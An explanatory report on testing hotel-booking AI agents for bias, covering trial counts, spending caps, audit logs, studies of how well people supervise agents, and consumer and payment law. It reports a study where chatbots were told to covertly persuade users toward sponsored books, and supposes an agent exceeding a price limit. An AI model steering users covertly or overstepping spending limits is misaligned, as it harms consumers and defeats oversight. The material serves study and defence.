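The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much single trials vary when the true share is 50% and when it is 60%.

Smaller effects take far more trials to detect, about 783 to tell a share of 55% from 50%. The company also needs more trials if it has to measure both shares, for example with and without a badge. Telling 60% from 50% then takes about 388 trials of each version.

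These figures assume independent trials, and repeated runs on the same two hotels are not independent. If the agent happens to like one hotel's name, that preference affects every run. Statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

m is the number of runs per pair of hotels, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs on different pairs) to 1 (identical). The table assumes ρ is 0.1, but a company would estimate it from a pilot test.

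| Pairs of hotels | Runs per pair | Total trials | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 200 |
| 6 | 33 | 198 | 47 |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 57 |

With six pairs, the effective number cannot exceed 60, however many times the company runs the test. Running fifty pairs six times each, three times in each order, would be enough.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* bases each of its price-equivalents on 1,152 trials but only six product pairs. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole pairs, which is the right approach, but warns that the margins can still be too narrow with so few pairs. The hotels in a test should also come from different cities and price ranges, because 50 pairs of London business hotels would reveal little about how an agent chooses between beach resorts.

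### What a mock booking site leaves out

Saved pages let a tester hold everything else fixed, but they leave out some factors that determine real bookings. Delta and United do not allow agents to make purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Other sites may block agents by accident, and fraud checks may flag legitimate purchases, leading to declined payments or cancelled orders (Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026)). An agent that compares hotels fairly in tests could still book the second-best one because the best hotel's site blocked it.

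On live sites, prices and availability change from one minute to the next and different visitors may see different pages, so two bookings can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. One solution is to run the agent there, stop it before payment and save every page it reads. With page-editing software such as Cherep and colleagues' ABxLab, a tester could run the agent simultaneously on two versions of a page, one with the options in their original order and one with the order reversed.

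Simulated customers are a poor replacement for real ones. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, simulated shoppers and people used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and picked the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because two people shopping in a huge catalogue would also rarely pick the same product. But the simulated shoppers' accounts of the experience were also more uniformly positive than people's, so a company that relied on them could miss complaints.

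### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and page design. The ACES shopping experiments showed that changing any of the three can alter a model's position bias, so old results may not hold after a change.

The 300 runs are few enough to repeat after every change to the model, the prompt or the reasoning effort, and whenever a major booking site redesigns its pages. The company should also repeat them on a schedule, because a supplier or a site can make changes without notice.

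Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a company tests an unbiased agent with 20 kinds of irrelevant change, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. The company can repeat any failed check on new hotels, or use a stricter threshold from the start. Cutting the risk per check to 0.25% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of trials needed in the 60% example from 194 to about 370.

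### Limits on what the agent may do

A spending cap works best when ordinary software enforces it, so that nothing the model reads can change it. The cap limits the loss from a biased choice but does not prevent one, because a hotel room just under the cap may still be a poor buy. The user also needs a cap on total spending, since an agent could make several bookings that each stay under the per-booking cap.

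According to Perez in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, the advance approvals that OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet could also be limited to particular categories and time periods. A user could then allow only hotel bookings in the week of a conference.

Refundable bookings let the user cancel if the agent chose badly. Suppose a room costs £105 without refunds and £112 with free cancellation. The refundable rate is worth paying if the chance that the user will want to cancel is more than one in 16 (£7 / £112). The user may never notice a biased choice, so the agent could repeat the search before the cancellation deadline with the hotels in a different order, and alert the user if it finds a clearly better room.

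An approval threshold should depend on the money at risk rather than the price, so a non-refundable room at £90 may need approval even if a £200 room with free cancellation does not. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), similarly includes mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions among the safeguards for its example of a shopping and finance agent, along with strong audit logs.

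Approving a ChatGPT Wallet purchase creates a record of it, Engadget reports, which could help in a dispute. To look for bias, a company needs a fuller record of each booking:

- the request, and the hotels on the page in the order the agent saw them
- the listings it opened, with their prices, badges and other claims
- the versions of the model and the prompt
- the hotel it chose, the runner-up and the stated reasons

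With this record, the company can replay a booking with the list reversed. It can also check whether the agent picks hotels near the top more often than similar hotels lower down. That comparison is only suggestive on live sites, because many of them list better hotels first.

### Whether people catch a poor choice

Approval prevents bad bookings only if users recognise them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a web agent as it worked on mock sites with manipulative designs, such as preselected boxes and hidden information. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as it did something unexpected, without having identified the trick.

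Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. They reported missing the manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and noticed that the bags might be too small only after returning to the site.

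An account of the agent's work does not reliably solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers with three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
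| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. That may be why the flowchart, which emphasized the process most, did worst. The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with different questions and only two wrong answers.

The researchers then built the checklist into a fuller display and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a gain to mean much in a study of this size. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the standard one, at 3.6. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before, so ordinary travellers might do worse.

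*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 36 people who supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

The largest experiment concerns deliberate steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

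| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people without using labels, only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. Adding labels made no statistically significant difference to how often people picked a sponsored book. List order alone had little effect on people's choices, so the reasons a model gives may influence users far more than the order of the options.

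It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. When the researchers offered people $1 for the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. An agent with an accidental bias also hasn't been told to persuade anyone, so its explanations may be less convincing. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that most people won't detect a biased recommendation by reading the arguments for it.

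These results favour showing the user a few alternatives alongside the agent's pick, such as the runner-up and the cheapest suitable room. Some participants in the studies asked for this, including one who wanted to see the top three choices before confirming. A company can test such a screen by inserting known bad picks and counting how many its testers reject. Even a good screen takes a lot of the user's attention. If 4% of bookings are poor and users catch half of them, they must review 50 bookings for every poor one they stop.

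### Who answers for a mistaken booking

The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that, under ordinary UK consumer law, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The binding rules are in legislation such as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

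In one CMA example, a service's agent finds the cheapest deals that match a customer's preferences. The results should match the request, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. The CMA also expects businesses to test agents before deploying them, check them regularly and fix problems quickly. A hotel agent that ignores a £150 limit clearly fails to match the request. It is less clear whether an agent falls short if it picks the first of two hotels because it is listed first, since both match the request. According to the research paper *Agentic AI and consumers*, an agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. That could cover an unintended bias, but the paper does not bind a court.

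The Payment Services Regulations 2017, a separate and binding set of British rules, generally make the payment provider bear the cost of an unauthorised transaction. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month without authorising any particular payment. It is then unclear which payments count as unauthorised. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, expects the answer to depend on how the rules on consent, liability and the card or account issuer's terms interact.

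British authorities have taken two steps toward possible changes in the rules for agent payments, though neither changes the law by itself. According to Payment Expert (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would examine whether these payments need new or different regulation. The government consulted in July on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

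According to the law firm Ashurst, the EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. A traveller who approved a particular hotel and price would probably struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised, even if the agent had passed over a better room.

In the United States, Regulation E sets binding rules for electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions*, current rules don't settle who is liable when an agent misreads an instruction.

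Card companies can offer more protection by contract. In April 2026 American Express announced purchase protection for errors by registered agents (Fortune (2026)). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as a future service for its US credit cards. It applies only if the agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer authorised and the purchase differs from that record. Before claiming, the customer must try to return the purchase if possible. Eligible claims cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result from the error.

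A traveller who asked for a refundable room under $200 and got a non-refundable one would have a good case under these terms. But claims may fail when the request is subjective, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, so a traveller who asked for the best hotel near the station might have no claim if the agent booked the first one listed.
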